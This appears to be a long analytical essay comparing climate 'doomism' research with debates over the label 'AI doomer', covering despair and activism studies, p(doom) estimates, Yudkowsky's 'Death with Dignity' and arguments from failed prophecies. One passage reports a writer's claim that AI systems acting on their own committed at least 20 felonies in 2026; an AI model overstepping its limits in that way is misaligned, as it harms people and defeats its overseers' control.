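action next time = *a* × action now + *b* × despair now + chance

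Here "action" and "despair" mean how far a person is above or below her own usual level of each. The first term accounts for the fact that someone who is unusually active tends to stay that way for a while. If despair reduces action, *b* is negative. A second equation of the same form predicts later despair from earlier action, so the researchers can test both directions.

In *When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025), Bird and her colleagues surveyed 871 people in February, May and August 2020, after the "black summer" bushfires in Australia. As in the earlier surveys, people's usual level of despair was related to their usual level of collective action. But when people despaired more than they usually did, the researchers found little sign that they later intended to do less or that their well-being declined. The results instead suggested that collective action and poor well-being come before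 despair. This fits the experience of the activist in *Kill Your Darlings*, whose full-time campaigning kept the climate constantly on her mind.

A larger Australian study shows that the choice of method can change the conclusion. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* uses four yearly surveys with 2,778 participants. Those who did more for the climate in their everyday lives also did more collectively in the same year, but when the researchers used the within-person model, they found little evidence that one led to the other in later years.

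The model has weaknesses too. A government decision could increase someone's despair and give them something new to protest against, which would hide any discouraging effect of the despair. The pandemic also limited what protesters could do in 2020. And because the model compares people with their own usual level, it is poor at detecting slow change. Someone who had lost heart and cut back before February, and stayed that way, would look like someone whose usual level was low. The study is good evidence that a rise in despair doesn't lead most supporters to give up within a few months, but it can't show the effects of years of despair.

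### Burnout

Despair might wear people out gradually. In *Thinking about the future* (2024), Bird and three colleagues describe climate burnout as a combination of exhaustion (feeling drained by the problem) and disengagement (wanting to withdraw from the movement). Bird's earlier surveys linked despair to burnout, and researchers who interviewed activists in other movements found that burnt-out people often step back, at least for a time. If climate campaigners do the same, the movement could lose members to despair, even though despairing people are unusually active.

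Bird and her colleagues ran two experiments in the United States to test whether simple exercises could weaken the link between despair and burnout. One group imagined a future in which people had dealt with the climate crisis, a second thought about concrete steps for overcoming the obstacles, a third did both, and a comparison group did neither. Each exercise alone helped in some respects, but not consistently, and the researchers were surprised that combining them didn't help. In Flinders University's *Combating ‘climate burnout’* (2024), Bird called for research into other ways of reducing exhaustion.

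The University of Hamburg's *Does Attention to Climate Change Lead to Stress and Burnout?* suggests outlining the next three steps and then imagining a society in which everyone has taken them. This may be good advice, but it goes beyond the experiments, in which people who imagined the future first and then planned the steps did not benefit.

The evidence is weakest for the first step in this supposed decline, from despair to burnout. The two are correlated, but the panel study found little sign that a rise in despair lowers people's well-being in the following months. Poor well-being seemed to lead to despair instead. Burnout scores also measure a wish to withdraw, and many people who want to quit something keep doing it.

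Despair about one's own life may discourage political action more than despair about politics does. Dolan (2025), in *New study on despair and voter turnout has troubling implications*, reports evidence that general hopelessness affects how people take part in politics and in their communities. A person who has lost hope about her health or her debts may have no energy left to vote, whereas despairing about climate policy implies still caring about politics.

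### What people are hopeful about

Critics of doomism usually recommend hope instead. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which includes personal habits, activism, support for policies and wanting to learn more. The average correlation between hope and engagement was 0.18, but it depended heavily on what people were hopeful about.

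| What people felt hopeful about | Studies | Average correlation with engagement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| A goal or a solution to climate change | 13 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.35 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 9 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.24 |
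| Climate change not being a serious problem | 5 | −0.40 | −0.52 to −0.26 |

People who are hopeful because they think the danger is small do less about it. Hope about climate change in general, the kind a cheerful news story might provide, was only weakly related to engagement. Hope about one's own actions had the strongest positive relationship with engagement. This kind of hope is close to efficacy, and it may partly result from acting, since people who already campaign have more reason to feel hopeful about campaigning. All of the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at the same time, so, like Bird's first surveys, they can't separate cause from effect.

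Geiger and colleagues also examined 33 attempts to increase people's hope, mostly with messages. These increased engagement by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.17). Messages that society could solve the problem had an effect of only 0.05. The largest effect, 0.49, came from a training programme and a computer simulation, but both studies compared participants before and after without a control group, so other influences could have contributed to the improvement. After the researchers excluded one extreme result, the attempts that raised hope the most did not raise engagement more than the others.

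Simply reversing these figures would not give the effect of despair. In Bird's climate survey, people's answers about despair were almost unrelated to their answers about feeling hopeful or optimistic, but rose and fell with their answers about anger. A campaigner can apparently despair of what governments are doing and still feel hopeful about something else, such as her own group. Only one of the 46 studies concerned committed climate activists, the people Mann worries about losing.

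### Expecting collapse and supporting sabotage

Holly Jean Buck, Janet Yang and Prerna Shah surveyed 1,400 American adults in January 2024. They distinguished climate distress, meaning general concern and anxiety, from "climate doom", the expectation that climate change will make society, politics and the economy break down. According to the University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025), people who expected this breakdown were more likely to support radical action, such as sabotage, threatening company executives or hacking fossil fuel companies' systems. People who were only distressed were not more likely to support such action. Neither group was more likely to support authoritarian policies such as population control.

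This belief falls short of doomism because it leaves open whether people could still prevent the collapse. Supporting sabotage in a survey is also much easier than committing it. People who already dislike the political and economic system may be more likely both to believe that it will collapse and to approve of attacking it. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that belief in catastrophe makes people passive, because the belief, unlike the feeling, was associated with support for more drastic action.

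The university's announcement nevertheless mentions that a sense of collective doom could hinder climate action. If some people respond to the prospect of collapse by threatening executives, they haven't given up, but they may drive away people who would have supported a peaceful movement. Mann's argument overlooks this possibility. A critic who worries about it should object to the kind of action doomism encourages, rather than claim that it encourages none.

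### Whether despair is ever the right response

Philosophers have asked whether despair about the climate is warranted, apart from whether it is useful. In 2014 Catriona McKinnon argued that it is not. As Nguyen presents it, her argument has four steps:

1. To despair of a goal is to judge that nothing one does can help to achieve it.
2. Despair is warranted only if that judgment is correct.
3. A person's actions can still make a difference to climate change.
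4. Despair about climate change is therefore unwarranted.

McKinnon also thinks despair is harmful, because people who keep telling themselves that something is impossible stop doing what would make it possible. Jakob Huber, another philosopher, makes an exception for temporary despair. He thinks it can stop people from engaging in wishful thinking, or from clinging to one goal when they should be working on another, but he values it only because it can help them hope better afterwards.

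Nguyen grants that individual actions make a difference but rejects McKinnon's first step. Nguyen argues that despair reflects a loss of agency, and that people can lose agency in ways other than being ineffective. Someone who flies from Edinburgh to Berlin contributes to warming but can't know whom her emissions will harm, or when. So many people are at risk that nobody can sensibly weigh them against the choice to eat a slice of cheese. Because the harm is remote, people easily deceive themselves about it, as do governments and companies. Nguyen concludes that a person who feels no despair has failed to grasp something about the problem. Nguyen also considers it unfair to tell young activists to stay hopeful, because this makes them choose between responding truthfully to the world and remaining effective.

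Nguyen is right that a response can be fitting without being useful. But the rest of the argument shows only that acting well on climate change is confusing and often frustrating. That doesn't make despair fitting, because Nguyen describes despair as seeing a situation as closed to intervention, and a situation can be confusing without being closed. If confusion and frustration were enough, despair would also have been a fitting response to the damage to the ozone layer, which had many scattered causes and distant victims. Governments have since largely brought that damage under control.

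In *The Value of Climate Despair* (2025), Menges and Altehenger give a better reply to McKinnon. They describe despair as an intense and painful emotion in which a person sees a great loss as very likely, certain or already past. Despair doesn't have to be about the person's own powerlessness. One of their examples is a woman from Kiritimati, a coral atoll in the Pacific, who expects rising seas to force her to leave. Another is someone who lost their family and house in a flood like the one that killed more than 200 people around Valencia in October 2024. Both can despair without being wrong about the facts or thinking that cutting emissions is pointless.

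This also explains how a person can despair and be right to keep working. Whether her despair is warranted depends on what she despairs of. The UNEP projections support despair about keeping warming below 1.5°C, but she would be wrong to despair of making any difference to how hot the world gets, for the reasons McKinnon gives.

Menges and Altehenger think such despair benefits people by helping them take in how bad a loss is and by showing others what they care about. They think it may also give people a pause to rethink their plans, but they base this on research about sadness and admit that it is "empirically informed armchair thinking". They don't claim that everyone should feel despair or that campaigners should spread it.

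The philosophers rely mainly on examples when they discuss whether despair reduces action. Menges and Altehenger cite a chapter by the sociologist Deborah Gould, who found widespread despair before and during the rise of direct-action AIDS activism in the United States in the mid-1980s. Gould wrote that despair "acted as a goad", pushing activists to try new and riskier tactics. Bird cites the same chapter for the opposite point, that despair can drain activists' energy and make them withdraw. Both effects could occur in one movement, in different people or at different times.

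Nguyen's main example is the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943, in which Jewish fighters resisted although they had no prospect of victory. Nguyen suspects that some of them acted from despair, but accepts that a deeper kind of hope may have moved others. Such cases show that people without hope sometimes fight, but they are a poor guide to what climate campaigners will do. The people in the ghetto could not escape the danger by staying at home, and the AIDS activists were watching their friends die. Most people in rich countries who despair about the climate can stop going to meetings and notice little immediate difference in their lives.

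### From belief to despair, and from despair to inaction

The second premise of the effect objection is that believing it is too late produces despair. Bird's surveys give this some support, since participants who saw a problem as unchangeable felt more despair about it. But part of the connection comes from how she measured despair, because one of the words she used in the first survey was "hopeless", which comes close to describing the belief itself. Nguyen also points out that two people can give the world the same chance of staying below 2°C, and want it equally, while one hopes and the other despairs. Huang likewise argues that pessimism about the environment need not bring a demotivating despair. The premise is plausible as a tendency, but it does not hold for every pessimist.

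The third premise, that despair reduces action, has much less support. Among people who still identify with the cause, those who despair more are if anything more active, and a rise in despair doesn't seem to make them do less over the next few months. The premise could still be true of people who gave up before any researcher reached them. To find out, researchers would have to recruit people when they first join climate groups and survey them for years, including after they leave.

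Fatalism could also prevent action without causing despair. Someone who calmly concludes that nothing will work, and so stops acting, would score low on any measure of despair. The correlation between fatalism and activism in Bird's first survey is slight evidence against this, but it came from 158 supporters of racial equality. It would be more useful to ask the Canadians who believe that climate action no longer matters whether they did more before they believed it.

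## What the label "AI doomer" means and who uses it

Michael Mann usually uses "climate doomer" to mean someone who thinks it is too late to act, but "AI doomer" may only mean someone who worries about extinction. People apply the AI label to three views, only one of which is doomism in the strict sense.

### Three views with one name

Many of those called AI doomers think extinction is plausible enough that the world should make some sacrifices to prevent it. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, drafted by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That summer, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. Someone who takes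 the risk this seriously can still expect things to turn out well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95% but thinks it is worth fighting. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similarly pessimistic. When a colleague surveyed MIRI's researchers around 2021, the five who replied put the chance of a disastrous outcome between 66% and 98%.

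Someone could also believe that extinction is inevitable and that nobody should bother trying to prevent it, but it is hard to name anyone prominent who does. For an article in December 2025, MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including Hinton and Bengio. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which reprints the article's opening, describes them as still deeply committed to their cause. But interviews with a movement's leading figures leave out the people who have quit it. Fatalism may be more common among readers of the warnings than among the people who write them.

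### What p(doom) leaves out

People in the field often state their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term probably first appeared in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Bengio began warning the public. In a survey that year, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance that, within 100 years, AI would cause humanity's extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of its power.

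Well-known AI researchers' estimates of the chance of doom range from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist) to more than 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). But people who give a number are often answering different questions. In 2023 newspapers reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, saw a 50% chance of doom. He meant the chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI, and he put the chance of extinction from building it at about 20%. Hinton gives more than 50% based on his own judgment alone, and 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's opinions.

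Even if everyone used the same definition, the number wouldn't show who had given up. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether governments ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A person's p(doom) is then a weighted average:

p(doom) = P(ban) × P(doom if there is a ban) + P(no ban) × P(doom if there is no ban)

The three people in this table all think a ban has a 9% chance of happening.

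| | Chance of doom without a ban | Chance of doom with a ban | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Gloomy fatalist | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Relaxed fatalist | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The campaigner and the gloomy fatalist would give an interviewer the same estimate of the danger. But the campaigner thinks a ban would cut the danger by 55 percentage points, so she has a strong reason to lobby for one if she thinks lobbying could help. If she thinks it couldn't, she is in much the same position as Jonathan Franzen, who knew what would limit warming but couldn't imagine governments doing it. Both fatalists believe a ban would change nothing, but nobody would call the relaxed one a doomer, because his estimate is low. To tell these people apart, an interviewer would have to ask how much they think the danger depends on what people do.

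### From peak oil to AI

The word *doomer* is much older than either debate. Merriam-Webster lists an old sense, a judge who pronounces sentence, and quotes a late 16th-century play in which a doomer foretells disaster. The modern sense took hold among people who expected the world to run short of oil. Wiktionary's first definition is someone who believes that oil depletion will inevitably cause a severe recession or depression and then a Malthusian catastrophe, in which there is not enough food for everyone. By 2008 some members of "peak oil" forums were calling themselves doomers. Not all of them were resigned to their fate. One, a US Army Ranger, advised the others to "adopt a positive attitude" while they prepared for collapse.

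In 2018 users of the anonymous message board 4chan began drawing a character called Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. They derived the name from "boomer", so it carried some mockery as well as hopelessness. Climate commentators took up the word the following year in response to Franzen's essay, and in 2020 the BBC reported on self-described "climate doomers" who admired Jem Bendell's *Deep Adaptation*.

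It is unclear who first applied the word to AI. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post usually called "Death with Dignity", and some readers complained in their replies of "doomerism" and "doomposting". They seem to have meant giving up, or encouraging others to, which is close to Mann's meaning. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, researchers and executives published open letters about extinction, one of which called for a pause in AI development. Critics began using "doomer" for people who supported such measures. By then the word had reached more people and lost most of its connection with fatalism.

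Merriam-Webster now defines a doomer as someone extremely pessimistic, either in general or about a particular issue "such as AI technology or the climate", and "often to the point" of believing that nothing can be done. Because of the word "often", the definition includes pessimists who still campaign as well as those who have given up.

### The search for another name

In 2023 Ruby, who helps run LessWrong, published "Some Reasons to Not Say 'Doomer'" there. Ruby argued that the label turns an estimate, which people should revise as evidence comes in, into an identity they will want to defend. Ruby also objected that outsiders had chosen the label, many of them meaning it as an insult, and that it was vague. Ruby had assumed it meant someone who put the chance of doom above 80% or so, but people at a party gave several other definitions. Ruby preferred to spell out the specific view or,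 failing that, to say "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned".

One regular replied that people at AI safety organisations in Berkeley often used "doomer" among themselves without hostility. Another pointed out that "AI pessimist" would also describe Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, researchers who harshly criticise both AI companies and the idea that AI will kill everyone. A third said that people who dislike a name have to supply a better one. The movement used to call itself the "AI safety community", but Yudkowsky had decided that the term now covered too many other concerns, and his replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on. This commenter therefore chose to use "doomer", considering it rude but more accurate than the alternative.

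In 2024 Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed a scale on which people below 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80% "AGI-grim". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever humans can do.) These names haven't caught on either. They sort people only by how worried they are, so the campaigner and the gloomy fatalist in the table would both be AGI-grim. Bensinger suggested separate terms for what people want done about AI, which is the more useful distinction here. A reporter could make it without new vocabulary by writing "people who want to ban superintelligence".

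### Who uses the label now

Many people who use the label want to dismiss the warnings. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising Donald Trump on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another investor working at the White House, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

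One disappointing product is evidence about how soon AGI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether it would be dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought many people should work on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away. Most of the people the magazine interviewed had moved their forecasts slightly later. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, another researcher. Someone who thought nothing could be done would have less reason to be grateful for more time.

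Later events also weakened the claim that the warnings had been disproved. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) is by a writer who had grown sceptical about AI after using GPT-4. He changed his mind when AI solved several of the greatest open problems in mathematics over the summer of 2026 and, by his count, AI systems acting on their own committed at least 20 felonies. He now wants voters and their representatives to take control of dangerous experiments away from AI companies. He writes that he has a reputation as both an "AI alarmist" and an "AI skeptic".

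Officials can dismiss the warnings without using the word "doomer". Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on his own industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Trump complained of "negative forces" who raised things that would never happen, and then of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Officials may need other accusations because it would be awkward to call Amodei and Altman doomers while they are building the technology. In October Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, an issue of his newsletter, described a campaign of personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety. He said its main target was effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Mowshowitz is not a neutral witness, since he puts his own p(doom) at about 70%.

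Reporters use "doomer" as shorthand. MIT Technology Review began its article with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer", then explained that many of these people would call themselves advocates for AI safety. The shorthand can mislead when a writer shifts from one meaning to another. A magazine article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), reported that doomers were tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". It quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technological safeguards in place. But Soares was talking only about those safeguards, and he thinks their failure is a reason to stop the companies.

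Genevieve Guenther, a climate writer whom Merriam-Webster quotes, would probably recognise what Soares said. She distinguishes doomerism based on misunderstood science, doomerism as a nihilistic pose, and doomerism that comes from political frustration, when people believe that those in power are happy to let the world burn. She considers the last the most reasonable and responds to it by urging people to act.

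Some people have adopted the label. Liron Shapira hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*, billed himself as "AI DOOMER" in the title of a 2025 episode, and asks his guests for their p(doom). In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, about how to prevent a catastrophe. They thought the Senate would never ratify a treaty with China, but expected an AI accident with a large death toll to frighten Trump and Xi into a deal. They want the United States to work out now how to enforce such a deal.

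### Doomers and alarmists

Mann accepts that climate change is dangerous and criticizes doomers because he fears they will stop fighting it. Sacks uses the same word for people who are trying hard to prevent a danger from AI that he thinks is exaggerated. Sacks's nearest counterpart in the climate debate is someone who calls Mann an alarmist and thinks he demands too much, which is almost the opposite of Mann's complaint that doomers do too little.

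If an AI campaigner says she isn't a doomer because she believes the catastrophe is preventable, she has answered Mann's complaint but not Sacks's. In June 2026 Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* said it was not too late to step back, but warned that the time to act was running out. That isn't doomism in the strict sense. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous would still object to the article, and would need evidence about the danger rather than reassurance that it can be prevented.

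People who say "AI doomer" differ from climate deniers, who reject a large and well-tested body of evidence that humans are warming the planet. No comparable body of evidence exists for extinction from AI, and experts as distinguished as Hinton and LeCun give probabilities for it that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Some campaigners have called their opponents "AI risk deniers", which wrongly implies that scientists have settled the question.

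Some writers use "doomer" in the same way about climate change and AI. In an October 2026 column for Townhall, Chris Talgo, editorial director of the Heartland Institute, claimed that climate activists had created a generation of neurotic doomers and that Americans were now falling for the same thing over AI and data centres. He quoted the Merriam-Webster definition, including the part about believing that nothing can be done, but in both cases he used the word to mean alarmists. His examples were people trying to do something, including Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had proposed a federal moratorium on data centres, and Brad Lander, a congressional candidate who had spoken of a "non-negligible chance" of human extinction. He complained that doomers support desperate measures, which people who thought all measures futile would not support.

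Talgo's column is also relevant to the Common Dreams argument that the Heartland Institute would publish Guy McPherson if doomism helped oil companies. Talgo attacks doomerism, but he uses the word to mean alarm rather than resignation, so his column can't show what the institute thinks of people who have given up.

Climate scientists don't use the word consistently either. Mann has applied it, or his phrase "soft doomism", to David Wallace-Wells and James Hansen, both of whom want much stronger action. The word's typical use therefore differs between the two debates, but with many exceptions. The contrast holds best for Mann's main argument, which is about people who give up.

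AI safety advocates also criticize fatalism among their own supporters, usually without calling anyone a doomer. In *AI #195*, a later issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz told readers not to give up on government action. He had found little sign of resignation at an AI conference in the autumn of 2026. In *The Curve Bends You*, he wrote that people there were terrified and, partly for that reason, hopeful, because fear at the AI companies had finally led them to speak up. The year before, he had thought the situation grim. The most serious criticism of this kind came earlier, when many safety advocates thought Yudkowsky himself had given up.

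### "Death with Dignity"

In "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would neither solve nor try very hard to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He argued that because survival was "unattainable", people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Taken literally, this is doomism in the strict sense, and it resembles Roy Scranton's call for "more hospice".

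But Yudkowsky's definition of dignity requires some chance of survival. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival (the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction), so each doubling of the odds earns one point. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, and ten doublings would turn 0.1% into a roughly even chance. If the chance were exactly zero, nobody could earn a point by doubling it. When Yudkowsky wrote of doubling the chance "from 0% to 0%", he must have been rounding down a very small number.

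Yudkowsky also called it ridiculous to think that dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle, because giving up wouldn't improve the odds. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by a LessWrong user, explains the purpose of the phrase. People who think nothing they can do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. Mann fears the same reaction, and responds by telling people it isn't too late. Yudkowsky thought it would be dishonest to offer much hope, so he gave people a goal they could make progress towards even if they expected to lose.

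The date led some readers to hope that the post was a joke. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues explained, with his approval, that only the title and the final answer were jokes and that MIRI had not given up. But Yudkowsky admitted to "trying a little less hard". He had burned himself out when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50%, and thought that if he couldn't stop the world from ending, he could be kinder to himself. His reduced effort is a small example of what the effect objection predicts, although exhaustion seems to have mattered as much as pessimism.

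Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but objected to its presentation. He found the phrase "die with dignity" depressing, and when he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. He preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing "plays to her outs" by working out which cards could still save her and playing as though she might draw one. Some readers replied that in real life nobody knows what the outs are, and that desperate people might fix on a reckless plan because they thought it was their only option.

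Ladish's position in this debate is the closest to Mann's, since he accepted the danger and worried that a gloomy message would discourage the people working on it. He had a little evidence for this. A leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt the researcher's motivation, though Ladish admitted that he didn't know how large such effects were. One reader of "Death with Dignity" commented that it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health, while another said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment. People who comment on a forum are still engaged enough to write, so these comments can't show how many readers lost interest.

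Within a year Yudkowsky was campaigning in public. His 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for governments to enforce an international shutdown, if necessary by attacking a data centre that broke the rules. He also gave a TED talk. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and its end-of-year update confirmed the shift. In 2025 MIRI described the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its publicity as something the organisation had never tried before.

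This campaign fits his advice to keep improving the odds, but he had changed his mind about how to do it. In 2022 he had written that the problem wasn't mainly political, because if the most careful companies held back, another would destroy the world about a year later. A worldwide shutdown is meant to prevent that. He was still among the most pessimistic people in the debate when he asked governments to act.

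## The objections to AI doom messaging, set against the climate objections

Mann's main complaint about climate doomers is that they have given up. Yudkowsky faced the same complaint and answered it by campaigning for a shutdown. Other critics think that AI warnings are speculation, that they benefit the companies building the technology, or that they do harm by frightening people. Each of these complaints resembles an objection from the climate debate, but some only superficially.

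### Accuracy without an agreed science

When Wallace-Wells wrote that the world was warming twice as fast as scientists had believed, Carl Mears could correct him because he had worked on the satellite record. Nobody can correct Yudkowsky's estimate of a 95% chance of extinction in that way. No one has built superintelligence, so no one has measured what it does, and researchers have no agreed theory that would predict it. Calling his estimate speculative is therefore a different objection from saying it contradicts the evidence.

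*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticizes the methods of much research on existential risk. It objects to simplistic models built around individual threats, to the assumption that technology follows a fixed course, and to decisions based on multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability when the probabilities are very uncertain. Cremer and Kemp argue that these habits take the field away from good practice in climate science and disaster planning. Kemp's criticism deserves attention because he wants researchers to study extreme outcomes more, and he also led the "Climate Endgame" paper.

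In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, grants that technology could in principle destroy humanity, but thinks people have no good grounds for saying that AI will do so soon. One of his examples is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when "transformative AI" would arrive. To simplify the analysis, Cotra assumed a path of development that her report called "relatively unrealistic". Another example is *AI 2027*, a scenario whose title some readers took as a prediction that the AI apocalypse would come in 2027. The team behind it then explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032.

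People made similar mistakes with RCP8.5. Climate modellers used it partly because it made their work easier, and readers took it for a forecast. Anyone who publishes a vivid scenario about either danger should say how likely it is, as Berg asked Wallace-Wells to do, so this part of the accuracy objection also applies to AI. But the committee that dropped the highest emissions scenario could cite the cost of renewables and recent emissions. AI forecasters can measure how fast systems are improving, but they have no agreed way to derive a probability of extinction from those trends.

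Landau-Taylor draws too strong a conclusion from this. In an earlier essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) wrote that there is no reason to think superintelligence is coming soon and that nobody has a justified model of when it will come. Without such a model, nobody has good grounds for thinking it is far off either. Poor evidence should make people less sure of every estimate, including LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%.

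Schliesser goes further, arguing that no facts anyone is likely to discover could dispel the dread of either climate change or AI. His reasons are that people disagree over who should pay for climate policy and what kind of society they want, and that machines may come to build their successors faster than people can follow. He underrates how much facts can help. The finding that warming roughly stops at net zero removed one reason for dread, and researchers might yet find a reliable way to check an AI system's goals. But he is right that someone would still have to decide what those goals should be, and that people will disagree about this much as they disagree about climate policy. He also thinks AI campaigners show too little curiosity about why the climate movement failed politically.

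### The argument from failed prophecy

Some critics skip the technical questions and point to history. According to The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You*, warnings about AI follow "the climate template" almost line for line. It recalls predictions of ice-free Arctics and drowned coastal cities, and complains that the dates passed while the demands for government control continued. One of its examples is Bill McKibben, who published *The End of Nature*, an early book on climate change, in 1989 and signed the statement on extinction from AI in 2023. The argument has three steps:

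1. People have repeatedly predicted that technology would destroy civilisation.
2. All of those predictions have failed.
3. The prediction about AI is therefore probably wrong too.

The argument is right that people have predicted the collapse of civilisation before. In his Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor traces these predictions to the end of the First World War, when thinkers across the West began to fear that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of metals, toxic pollution, nuclear winter and global warming.

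The second step is also true, but the predictions failed for different reasons. Some were wrong about how the disaster would happen. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of "cobalt bombs" that would spread long-lasting radiation, and people feared they would kill all life. Nobody built one, and Landau-Taylor adds that the weather would spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe.

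Other predicted disasters did not happen partly because people acted. Landau-Taylor notes that most wealthy countries made their industries clean up in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. In 2012 the writer Matt Ridley published a similar list of predicted catastrophes that had not happened. In *How Technology Might Avert an Apocalypse*, deapbluesea summarised it as showing how human innovation had averted disasters, "real or imagined". If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can later look like a false alarm.

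Baldwin's prediction failed differently, because he foresaw a real disaster but exaggerated it. Civilisation survived the Second World War, but by Landau-Taylor's own estimate the war killed around 7% of Europe's population. Someone who dismissed Baldwin in 1932 because civilisation had survived every earlier war would have been right that it would survive again, but badly unprepared for the bombing. LeCun has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. In response to critics like him, algon33 argues in *the doomers were right* that people who warned about milder changes were not always wrong either.

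Even if every failed prediction counted equally, the record would be weaker evidence against AI catastrophe than it sounds. If people have made 20 predictions of technological apocalypse and all have failed, a traditional rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one to the number that came true and two to the total. The next prediction then has a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in the 2023 survey, so on this count the failures support roughly the level of risk that many of them already accept. With 200 failed predictions, the figure would be about 0.5%. The result depends on which predictions one counts, and the rule assumes that a mistake about coal supplies is as relevant to AI as a mistake about computers.

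The record also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Anyone who checks will find that every such prediction has failed, even if the danger was serious each time. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of famine or flooded cities, because people would have been around to see those come true. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* wrongly predicted mass starvation in the 1970s.

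The Dossier also calls the warnings unfalsifiable. If AI causes mass layoffs, campaigners can call that proof of the danger, and if it doesn't, they can say the catastrophe is only delayed. This is a fair complaint against anyone who never says what would change their mind. But it fits poorly with the charge that climate predictions came with dates and failed, since a failed prediction was falsifiable. Most of The Dossier's evidence about AI concerns jobs, and employment figures are a poor measure of the risk of extinction.

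Schliesser gives an example of a better way to dispel a fear of the end of the world. Newton's theory of gravity left open whether the solar system was stable or planets might one day collide. Mathematicians and astronomers worked on the problem through the eighteenth century and, without appealing to the failure of earlier prophecies, found the system more stable than people might have hoped.

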